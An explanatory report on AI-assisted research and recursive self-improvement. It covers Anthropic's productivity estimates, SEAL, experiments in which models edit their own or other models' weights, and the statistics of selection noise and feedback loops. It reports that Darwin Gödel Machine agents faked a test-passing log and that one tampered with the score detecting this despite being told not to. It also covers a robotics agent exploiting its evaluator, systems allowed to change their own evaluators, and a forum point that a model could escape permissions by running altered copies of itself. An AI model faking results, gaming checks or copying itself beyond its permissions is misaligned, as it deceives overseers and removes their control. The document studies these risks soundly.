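In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

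The effect on the company's overall progress seems to be smaller still. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Amdahl's law shows how this can be consistent with the other figures. If writing code is half of the work and becomes eight times as fast, the work as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the work includes deciding what to try, waiting for training runs and checking the results.

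Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now reads every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, which human engineers had missed.

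Research judgement is harder to automate than coding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that agents can write and run all the code for a research project without producing research that experts in the subject accept.

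Anthropic's own data on research decisions suggest that Claude models can often improve on a researcher's mistake but rarely on a good decision. The company took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to go off course, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. On a separate set of 127 moments in which the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20%.

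John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have used older models to help write the code for newer ones for years. In his view, attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps, and pointed to the rising share of research that Claude does. That share measures how much work people have handed over. Aguirre's conclusion also needs evidence that new models are arriving sooner, or turning out better, than they would have otherwise.

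## Can a model change its own weights?

A model can change its own weights by writing training data that an ordinary training program then uses to adjust them, as in SEAL, a 2025 system. It can also write code that directly replaces chosen numbers in the weight files. Two research groups reported success with direct edits in November 2026, and in one of the two experiments the model edited a copy of itself.

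### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which lets a model choose how it learns from new text. The model writes a self-edit, which contains training data for updating its own weights and sometimes settings for the update, such as how large each adjustment should be. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry, a self-edit might restate this as "Before 1932, people crossed the river by ferry" and "The bridge made the ferry unnecessary".

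SEAL has two loops, one inside the other:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate self-edits.
2. In the inner loop, a standard training program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each candidate, which means giving it a short round of extra training.
3. Each updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its score is the reward for that self-edit.
4. In the outer loop, the training program adjusts the original model so that it writes more self-edits like those that earned the highest rewards.

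If θ stands for the weights and SE for a self-edit, the inner loop computes

θ′ = Train(θ, SE)

and the outer loop tries to raise the average score of θ′.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, with the passages hidden while the model answered. The model scored 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages themselves and 47.0% after fine-tuning on SEAL's self-edits. The self-edits also worked better than training data written by GPT-4.1, so the outer loop had taught the model to write material that suited its own training.

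The outer loop takes a lot of compute because every reward requires a training run. If a model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, one round takes 250 small training runs and 250 tests. Fine-tuning on new text can also overwrite what the weights already store, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. SEAL's reward covers only the new passage, so it doesn't discourage forgetting, and accuracy on earlier passages fell as the model trained on later ones.

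*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that a system uses to change itself. In SEAL, self-edits can contain only data and settings. The model chooses what to train on, and a human-written training program calculates the new value of each weight.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a much smaller model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post on what they call weight-space programming. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights. The small model often repeated itself endlessly while working on mathematics problems. It hit the 32,768-token limit in 85 of its first 96 test answers, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

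Astra could read and change the small model's weights in Python and run the model up to 50 times on practice problems. It did not use gradients, the calculations used in training to determine which way to move each weight. Instead, it looked for the cause of the repetition and linked it to one direction in the hidden states, the numbers passed between layers. A direction is a particular pattern of change across those numbers. Astra weakened the output of layers 15 and 19 in that direction, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The Russian business site Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

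| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row largely explains the others. The share of MATH-500 answers that ended before the limit rose by 60 percentage points, while the share of correct answers rose by 40. The small model could evidently solve many of these problems already but kept generating text until it ran out of tokens.

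Takehi and colleagues tested this explanation on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. Astra's edits raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, and *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) reports that they had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it edited, as Hindustan Times notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can understand a network of its own size. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the newspaper that Astra could probably make the edits only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people made such edits. If he is right, the method is less surprising but just as useful for the small model.

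### A model edits a copy of itself

Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which a model edited its own weights. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a session of a few hours to get better at competition mathematics.

The session began with a diagnosis. The model answered 256 practice problems and received its graded answers, along with the share that had run out of tokens. In each later turn, it could take one of three actions:

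- It could run Python code that read its weights or wrote new values into them, up to 200 times.
- It could have the original model, the edited model or both answer practice problems.
- It could read the hidden states that its weights produced on texts of its choice.

The last two actions shared a budget of 20 requests, but a single request could cover hundreds of answers.

The Python session had no graphics processor or internet access. It switched gradients off and blocked any code that would compute them, run an optimiser or load a model. It also blocked edits to the network's input and output layers, and edits that multiplied a whole array of weights by one number, because such edits can have much the same effect as changing how randomly the model picks its tokens. The model could change everything else, as long as it chose the new values by writing code.

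The model doing the reasoning kept its original weights throughout. Its edits took effect only when it requested a run of the edited version, so a bad edit couldn't damage its reasoning mid-session.

When the model compared both versions, each answered the same problems with the same random seeds. Fan and colleagues call this a paired test. If each version answers problem i several times, let dᵢ be the edited version's share of correct answers minus the original's. For m problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

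δ = (d₁ + … + dₘ) / m

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose the differences on four problems are +0.5, 0, +1 and −0.5. The estimated gain is 0.25, or 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 32 points, so we can learn almost nothing from the test. Pairing removes only some of the noise, because the software doesn't reproduce an answer exactly even with the same seed and weights.

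### What the edit does to a matrix

A matrix of weights turns one list of numbers into another. The researchers supplied a helper function that weakens a matrix's output in one direction:

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Here W is the matrix, u is a list of numbers of length one that marks the direction, and α is the fraction to remove. In a real layer, u has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how it works. Take

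```
W = | 2  1 |        u = | 0.6 |        α = 0.05
    | 1  3 |            | 0.8 |
```

First, uᵀW measures how much each column of W points along u. The results are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. Multiplying u by these two numbers gives the part of W that writes in the direction u, and the edit subtracts 5% of it:

```
uuᵀW = | 1.2  1.8 |        W′ = | 1.94  0.91 |
       | 1.6  2.4 |             | 0.92  2.88 |
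```

For the input (1, 0), the original matrix gives (2, 1) and the edited one gives (1.94, 0.92). The output's component along u falls from 2 to 1.9, the intended 5%, and the component at right angles to u doesn't change. The edit can therefore change all four numbers in the matrix and still affect only one direction in the output.

To find u, the model averaged its own hidden states over 20 answers that had run out of tokens, subtracted the average over 20 that had finished, and scaled the difference to length one. If u is related to failing to stop, reducing how much the model writes along u might help it finish.

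### From 57.2% to 63.8%

In its first session, the 27-billion-weight model found that one of its answers was repeating the same four sentences every 32 tokens, even though it had already reached a result. It removed half of what seemed to be the loop's direction from ten of its weight matrices. This helped on the ten looping problems it had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so it withdrew the edit.

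Its second session limited answers to 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, which made each test faster. The model first edited layers near the end of the network, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but those edits mostly made it worse. It then tried layer 8 of 64 and removed 5% of the direction from the two matrices that write that layer's output. Accuracy on 39 practice problems rose from 22.4% to 29.6%, and the model submitted the edit. Fan and colleagues then tested it on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers each at the full token limit, and the score rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain passed the test they had fixed in advance (p = 0.038), but it was about a seventh of the gain on the practice problems.

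The larger gains came from a second set of sessions with an extra check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the researchers' software tested it once on practice problems that the model couldn't read or use. The model could also compare up to four edits in one request. In the eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Two of the submitted edits clearly raised the score on the 490 held-out problems, one by 4.0 points and the other by 6.6, to 63.8%. The third gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model had submitted nothing in two earlier sessions.

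For the best edit, the model raised a number called the time-step bias by 0.5 in every layer that uses linear attention, rather than making an edit of the form W − αuuᵀW. Most of this model's layers use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, and a higher time-step bias makes that memory fade faster. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. A plausible explanation is that the faster fading may have made it easier to escape from a loop.

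This was a simple edit, closer to adjusting one setting than to repairing a circuit. A script that tried a few values for each kind of bias and tested them on the practice problems might have found it too. The result is still useful because the improvement is in the weights and requires no extra computation for each answer. But it is weaker evidence that the model understands its own workings than the careful comparison of hidden states that produced the 1.1-point gain.

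### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed edit on undamaged weights is hard to interpret, since there may have been no simple fault to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as the matrix's normal values. The damaged copy answered none of 200 held-out problems correctly. They then gave the copy to the undamaged model and told it that some of the copy's values were corrupted, but not where or how.

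The model first guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers, but edits there didn't help. It then wrote code to compute the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no more than about 162 in any other matrix. The model capped the weights at 15 times the typical size in the faulty matrix and in 19 others it also suspected.

The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the held-out problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Applying only the change to the faulty matrix brought the copy to 55.0%, so the changes to the 19 healthy matrices had lowered its score. The repair also worked on tasks that the session had never tested. Across six sets of questions about images, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score.

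The model located a real fault in a network of its own size, without a procedure written for that kind of fault. But the fault was easy to find once the model compared the right numbers. The researchers had first tried weaker noise, at 20 and 60 times the normal spread, which left accuracy about the same. To break the network, they had to make the damage so large that it stood out by almost a factor of nine.

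The weaker noise also explains why such a crude repair was enough. The model only reduced the noise to about ten times the normal spread, but that was well below a level that had already proved harmless. The repaired rows were still as unrelated to the original values as the noise had been.

### Working code was not enough

Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. At the start, all of them left many answers unfinished because they reached the token limit. The table shows the sessions in which each model worked on its own weights.

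| Model | Code that ran without an error | Paired tests | What happened to the edit | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10% | 0 | Made none | None |
| 4B | 88% | 17 | Withdrawn at the end | Fell to 0% in its own tests |
| 9B | 63% | 18 | Submitted | Fell from 47.5% to 0% on held-out problems |
| 27B, first session | 75% | 5 | Withdrawn | None |
| 27B, second session | 88% | 15 | Submitted | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on held-out problems |

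The 2B model could hardly write code for the task. It once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit.

The 4B model is the most informative case, because its code ran as often as the 27B model's did in its second session. It added random noise to parts of its weights and tried changes to the structure of its attention layers. In all 17 paired tests, the original version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 arrays of weights, and it withdrew them only at the end.

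The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests couldn't show a drop in accuracy. It then submitted an edit that left it producing garbled text. In its repair session, its code once printed the spread of every output matrix. The damaged matrix had a spread about eight times as large as any other, but the model didn't mention it. None of the three smaller models repaired its copy.

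These programs compiled and ran, which much generated code fails to do. They failed because the model made changes without good reason or didn't act on the results. The 27B model also made several harmful edits in its second session, but it measured their effects and dropped them.

The table compares sizes that were not tested equally. Each smaller model had one complete session on its own weights, while the 27B model had two, and then the eight with the extra check. With the token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27B model didn't improve itself either. It succeeded only when shorter answers allowed more tests, and the smaller models were never run that way. The repair task is better evidence, since every size had one session of about the same length and only the 27B model succeeded, but this is still one attempt per size in one family of models.

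### How far this is from repeated self-improvement

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, each of the eight sessions starts from the original weights. The gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points therefore come from three separate edits to the same starting model and are not cumulative. Fan and colleagues write that the model "keeps getting better" over the sessions, and their graph does show a steady rise, because each submitted edit replaces the previous one as the version in use. Three unrelated edits in random order would produce a steady rise one time in six.

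No edited model ran the next session; the paper leaves that for future work. It isn't clear that the best edit would make the model better at editing, although finishing more of its answers could also help it with long diagnoses.

People also supplied much of the method. The instructions told the model to look at its unfinished answers first, find the components behind the failure, test changes at several strengths, and keep only those that helped on new problems. The helper function provided the type of edit the model used at layer 8. In the eight later sessions, the researchers' software tested the edits on unseen problems, and most failed. The 27B model had also withdrawn a weak edit without that check, so it deserves some of the credit for its caution. The smaller models received the same advice but made little use of it.

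All the evidence comes from one model family. The model edited its own weights using only mathematics problems. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the paper appeared, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

### Has any edit added a new ability?

Almost all the room for improvement in Fan and colleagues' test lay in unfinished answers. In the diagnosis at the full token limit, the 27B model got about 158 of 256 problems right, ran out of tokens on about 90, and finished with a wrong answer on only about eight. An edit that made the model much better at mathematics but no better at finishing would have had little effect on its score.

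Of the 3,920 pairs of answers compared for the layer-8 edit, 289 were right only with the edit and 247 only without it, a net gain of 42. The edit turned 276 unfinished answers into correct ones and 235 correct answers into unfinished ones, so finishing more answers accounts for 41 of the 42. There is no such breakdown for the 6.6-point edit, but it also left fewer answers unfinished.

Finishing more often matters because a model that reaches the answer sooner is cheaper to run and more useful. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers on the held-out problems met the researchers' definition of a loop. More tokens wouldn't help an answer stuck in a loop, but many of the others were probably still making some progress when they ran out of tokens. The natural comparison is therefore with the original model at a much higher token limit. If it then solved the same problems, the edit would have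 saved computing without extending what the model can do.

The repair restored an ability that the researchers had removed, and Astra's edit let Qwen use an ability that repetition had blocked. Gemma had no such obstacle and barely improved. SEAL did add new facts to the weights, which the model could then recall without seeing the passages they came from. But it used gradient training, and recalling a new fact is a smaller change than learning to solve a new kind of problem.

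Astra came closest to creating an ability by direct editing in another experiment that Hindustan Times describes, where it programmed the weights of a network that can play the board game Go. This shows that a model can write working behaviour into weights without training. But the network was small and Go has fixed rules, so Astra could plan what each part should do. Nobody has a comparable plan for a language model's billions of weights.

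## What limits repeated self-modification?

An agent that edits itself many times has to avoid accumulating damage and recognise which edits help. Both depend heavily on the check that decides which edits to keep.

### How damage builds up

Suppose each edit an agent makes to its own scaffold has a 10% chance of breaking something. If the agent keeps every edit, the chance that everything still works after 20 edits is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose it runs tests after each edit, the tests catch 95% of the breakages, and the agent undoes those edits. An edit then does lasting damage only if it breaks something and the tests miss it, which happens 0.5% of the time. The chance of surviving 20 edits rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. For n edits, a breakage rate b and a catch rate c, the formula is

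P(survival) = (1 − b(1 − c))ⁿ

The table gives the chance of surviving 20 edits.

| Edits that break something | No tests | Tests catch 95% | Tests catch 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 12% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | Almost 0% | 60% | 95% |

An agent that breaks something in half its edits but has excellent tests is much safer than one that breaks something in 5% of its edits and has no tests. In the formula, halving the breakage rate helps as much as halving the share of breakages that the tests miss. In practice, test quality usually matters more because it is easier to improve by a large factor. Without tests, the agent would have to cut its breakage rate from 10% to 0.5% to reach the same 90%. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-modifications produced an agent that could no longer edit code, but the search still made progress because it discarded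 those agents.

The calculation assumes that edits fail independently and that the tests are equally likely to catch any fault, but neither is quite true. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, and tests that miss one type of fault will probably miss it again. Faults therefore cluster, as errors do within a single program, so more runs stay undamaged than the calculation predicts and the rest have more damage. The falling scores in *SlopCodeBench* suggest that breakages may also become more common as the agent's code grows.

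Better tests don't solve every problem. An agent whose tests catch 95% of breakages has only a 37% chance of surviving 200 edits, and the tests would have to catch 99.5% to restore that chance to 90%. The agent can't undo an edit that deleted the only working copy of its code, and an edit that disables the tests makes every later test result meaningless. If none of the 20 edits helps, even perfect tests leave the agent no better than it started, and it needs a better source of edits to improve.

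### Why the best score is usually too high

Choosing the best of several working versions is harder than spotting a crash, because the choice depends on a noisy score. Suppose an agent produces 20 equally good variants of itself, each with a 50% chance of solving any given task. On 60 tasks, the standard deviation of a variant's score is √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 62%, which is 12 points above the variant's true success rate.

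Real benchmarks are usually less noisy than this, because they include some tasks that every variant solves and some that none do. If the outcome is uncertain on only 20 of the 60 tasks, the best score is about 7 points too high. Testing on four times as many tasks halves the error. The error grows slowly with the number of variants, reaching about 16 points for 100 variants under the original assumptions.

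Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyse a search that accepts any proposal that beats the current version's score. They assume that no proposal is really any better and that the errors in the scores are independent. The second score then has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. For N proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

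1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

With 99 useless proposals, the search accepts about four, and the score rises by an average of 2.51 standard deviations. On the 60 tasks above, that would look like four successful self-modifications and a gain of 16 points.

Testing on new tasks corrects this error. If researchers score the chosen variant on 60 new tasks, its expected score is the true 50%, because its luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over, though the actual score will still be noisy. If they then try several versions on the new tasks and report the best result, they introduce the same error again.

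Selection noise alone can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. If 80 variants were no better than a starting agent that solves 20% of tasks, the best score among them on 60 tasks would show an apparent gain of only about 13 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from each search on the other search's benchmark. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, and the agent selected on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0%. These gains were smaller than those on the benchmarks used in the searches, but the agents had not been selected for their scores on these tasks.

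Other systems' gains have carried over less well to new tests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems and found that in 24 of them, gains reported during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. In one, a version of the method got the study's highest score, 92.8, on the tasks used to guide it, but its average on different tasks stayed within a point of the original scaffold's. Another study retested 23 of its best candidates, and 19 of them averaged lower on the retests than they had scored the first time, as expected from selection noise.

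A stricter rule for accepting changes can also help. REUSE, a 2026 method that accounts for repeated use of the same benchmark, reduced the share of false promotions in its developers' experiments from as much as 20.7% to zero. But strict rules generally also reject some improvements that are real but small.

### Gaming the score

Testing on new problems doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. A search that keeps the highest-scoring version will keep it even if it got that score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

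In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary of a system it developed with a university laboratory, Sakana AI reports that agents sometimes pretended to use a tool. One made up a log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, and later relied on that log as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers created a score for detecting this behaviour and asked the system to improve that score. Some of the resulting agents addressed the problem, but one got a perfect score by tampering with the detection, which it had been explicitly told not to do.

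The researchers noticed because the archive recorded every change to the code. They couldn't have learned this from the score, since an agent that had really solved the problem would also have scored perfectly. One precaution is to keep whatever determines the score out of the agent's reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. But of the 90 studies in the survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 14 let the system change its evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those report no fixed outside standard.

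An agent can also exploit a score that it can't edit. In a robotics project that the same survey describes, the evaluator counted a target as reached when the agent got to the surface of an imaginary sphere around it, and the agent learned to stop exactly there. The agent's changes repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If b is the first grader's bias in favour of a system, the expected result of a separate test is

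measured gain = true gain + λ × (change in b)

where λ measures how far the second grader shares the bias. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the second grader is the first one used again in the same way. In one experiment, a model trained on its own judgements raised its pass rate from 72% to 94%, while the share of its answers that matched a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of its wrong answers, so using a different model didn't bring λ down to zero. For code, running it against well-chosen tests is usually a more independent check than asking another model.

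### How much does source code matter?

People disagree about how much a neural network could gain from having its code rewritten, even if the rewrites could be checked reliably. Sceptics argue that it would gain little, because its ability lies in its weights rather than in the short program that runs them. Each further gain in ability takes a larger multiple of computing, and they doubt that any rewrite would change this.

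The source code also includes the program that trains the network, and improvements to that program have been very large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. People also learn language from far less text than these models do, so more efficient ways to learn must exist, although they may not work in today's kind of network.

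Sceptics can answer that most of this progress needed growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If developers stopped adding computing power, further work on the code might achieve much less.

So far, people have also done most of this work. The Decoder reports on METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The project's 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each, and AI agents made only small contributions. METR roughly estimates that each 1% gain took people 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by quickly collecting those within its reach.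 Making the robot faster without extending its reach still leaves the higher apples for people.

Every layer is now editable, including the weights. Those on the other side of the debate argue that if ability lies in the weights, a system that can change them, or the code that produces them, can in principle change its ability.

The sceptics can reply with Turing's caveat that write access alone doesn't let a machine achieve much. None of the experiments described so far shows a system making a long series of large improvements to itself.

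Sceptics are right that a model's ability is stored in its weights, but the code that produces those weights still matters. The cost of full-size training runs is a stronger reason for scepticism, because it will keep progress through training code slow unless small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

In an older forum discussion, *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, one participant argued that new tools for altering compilers and operating systems had made it practical to test self-modification. Another replied that learning already changes an agent, so making self-modification safe is much like making learning safe, and couldn't think of an experiment with the AI of the time that would reveal anything new. The 2026 experiments did reveal something new, for example that a model can write working code to edit its weights and still ruin them. It is still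 true, as the second participant also said, that AI systems have to learn, whereas developers could probably switch off deeper forms of self-modification.

### Ability and permission

A deployed model normally can't write to its own weights, even if it could improve them. The experiments with direct edits were possible only because researchers gave the models access. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents write access to the scaffold but ran them in isolated environments, with time limits and restricted internet access. These experiments measure what a model can do with that access, but whether a product based on the same model changes itself depends on the permissions its developer sets.

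Permissions can fail to prevent self-modification. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that self-modification is a special case of running arbitrary code, because a system can start an altered copy of itself instead of changing the original. It could do this on a rented computer or by exploiting a security flaw. Security researchers have long tried to prevent unauthorised code from running, yet they still find new flaws every year. To copy itself completely, though, a hosted model would need its weights and a place to run them. An agent with access only to its scaffold could copy and change the scaffold, but it would still depend on the developer's servers for the model.

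### Do systems get better at improving themselves?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, September 2026), the broadest assessment so far, identifies the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and a lack of independent validation. The survey, which had not been peer reviewed, concludes that systems can retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Existing studies don't establish that self-improvement can be unrestricted or reliably accelerate.

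To test whether an editor has improved, researchers can give the old and new editors the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the agents they produce. If the starting agents differ, the comparison can mislead, even when those agents have the same score. Suppose either editor would raise agent A's score by 10 points and agent B's by 80, because B has a fault that is easy to fix. If the old editor is tested on A and the new one on B, the new editor will look eight times as good even though the two are equal.

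Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 23 of 26 studies claiming a better editor made some related comparison, but only four used the same starting point with a matched budget. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the updated editor gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9. In another, STOP, the improved editor helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A separate same-start comparison in the AIDE² project ended at 0.780 for one editor and 0.782 for the other, which the researchers called inconclusive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor shows whether letting the editor change helps over a whole run, but it doesn't isolate how much better a later editor is than an earlier one.

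Few of the studies show that their results are repeatable. Of the 90 that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, 60% used test tasks that were not used to choose changes, and only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested the outcomes. Both figures may be too high. An AI assistant first classified the studies, and when a person independently classified a sample of 30, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. In the corrected sample, the figures for systems described as recursively self-improving were 45% and 14%.

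*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement. Each system has to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue along a sequence of systems. Comparing two editors can provide evidence for one step, but it can't show that the gains continue.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

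Recursive improvement doesn't require a single AI that rewrites itself. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it can also happen through a research process that combines agents, people, automated evaluators and computing. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this wider process could accelerate without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it requires

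(return to research) × (effect of better models on research) × (effect of better algorithms on models) > 1

Each term compares a change in one quantity with the change it causes in the next:

- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less training compute. The researchers assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
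- The effect of better models on research is the percentage by which research effort rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Research effort here includes the work that models do.
- The effect of better algorithms on models is about 6.5. A 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 0.065 points to the index.

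The second term is the least certain, so the researchers calculate how large it would have to be for each gain in efficiency to produce another of the same size. They get 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point. At that level, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by about 1%, enough to produce another 1% gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that level if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

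Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity then and now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, each point raised productivity by an average of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. An initial 1% gain would then lead to another of about 0.6%, then one of 0.35%, and so on. AI would still speed up research, but the effect would fade unless developers kept adding people or computing power.

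The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, which would make the true effect lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but that it appears to be strengthening and could become strong enough in the near future.

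Even then, the acceleration might not last. Research could run short of computing power for experiments or useful training data, and some improvements have a limit. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Progress might also be concentrated in work that computers can easily check, such as speeding up code, without reaching the rest of the economy. But the estimate leaves out the revenue from better models, which can pay for more chips and strengthen the feedback.

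In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
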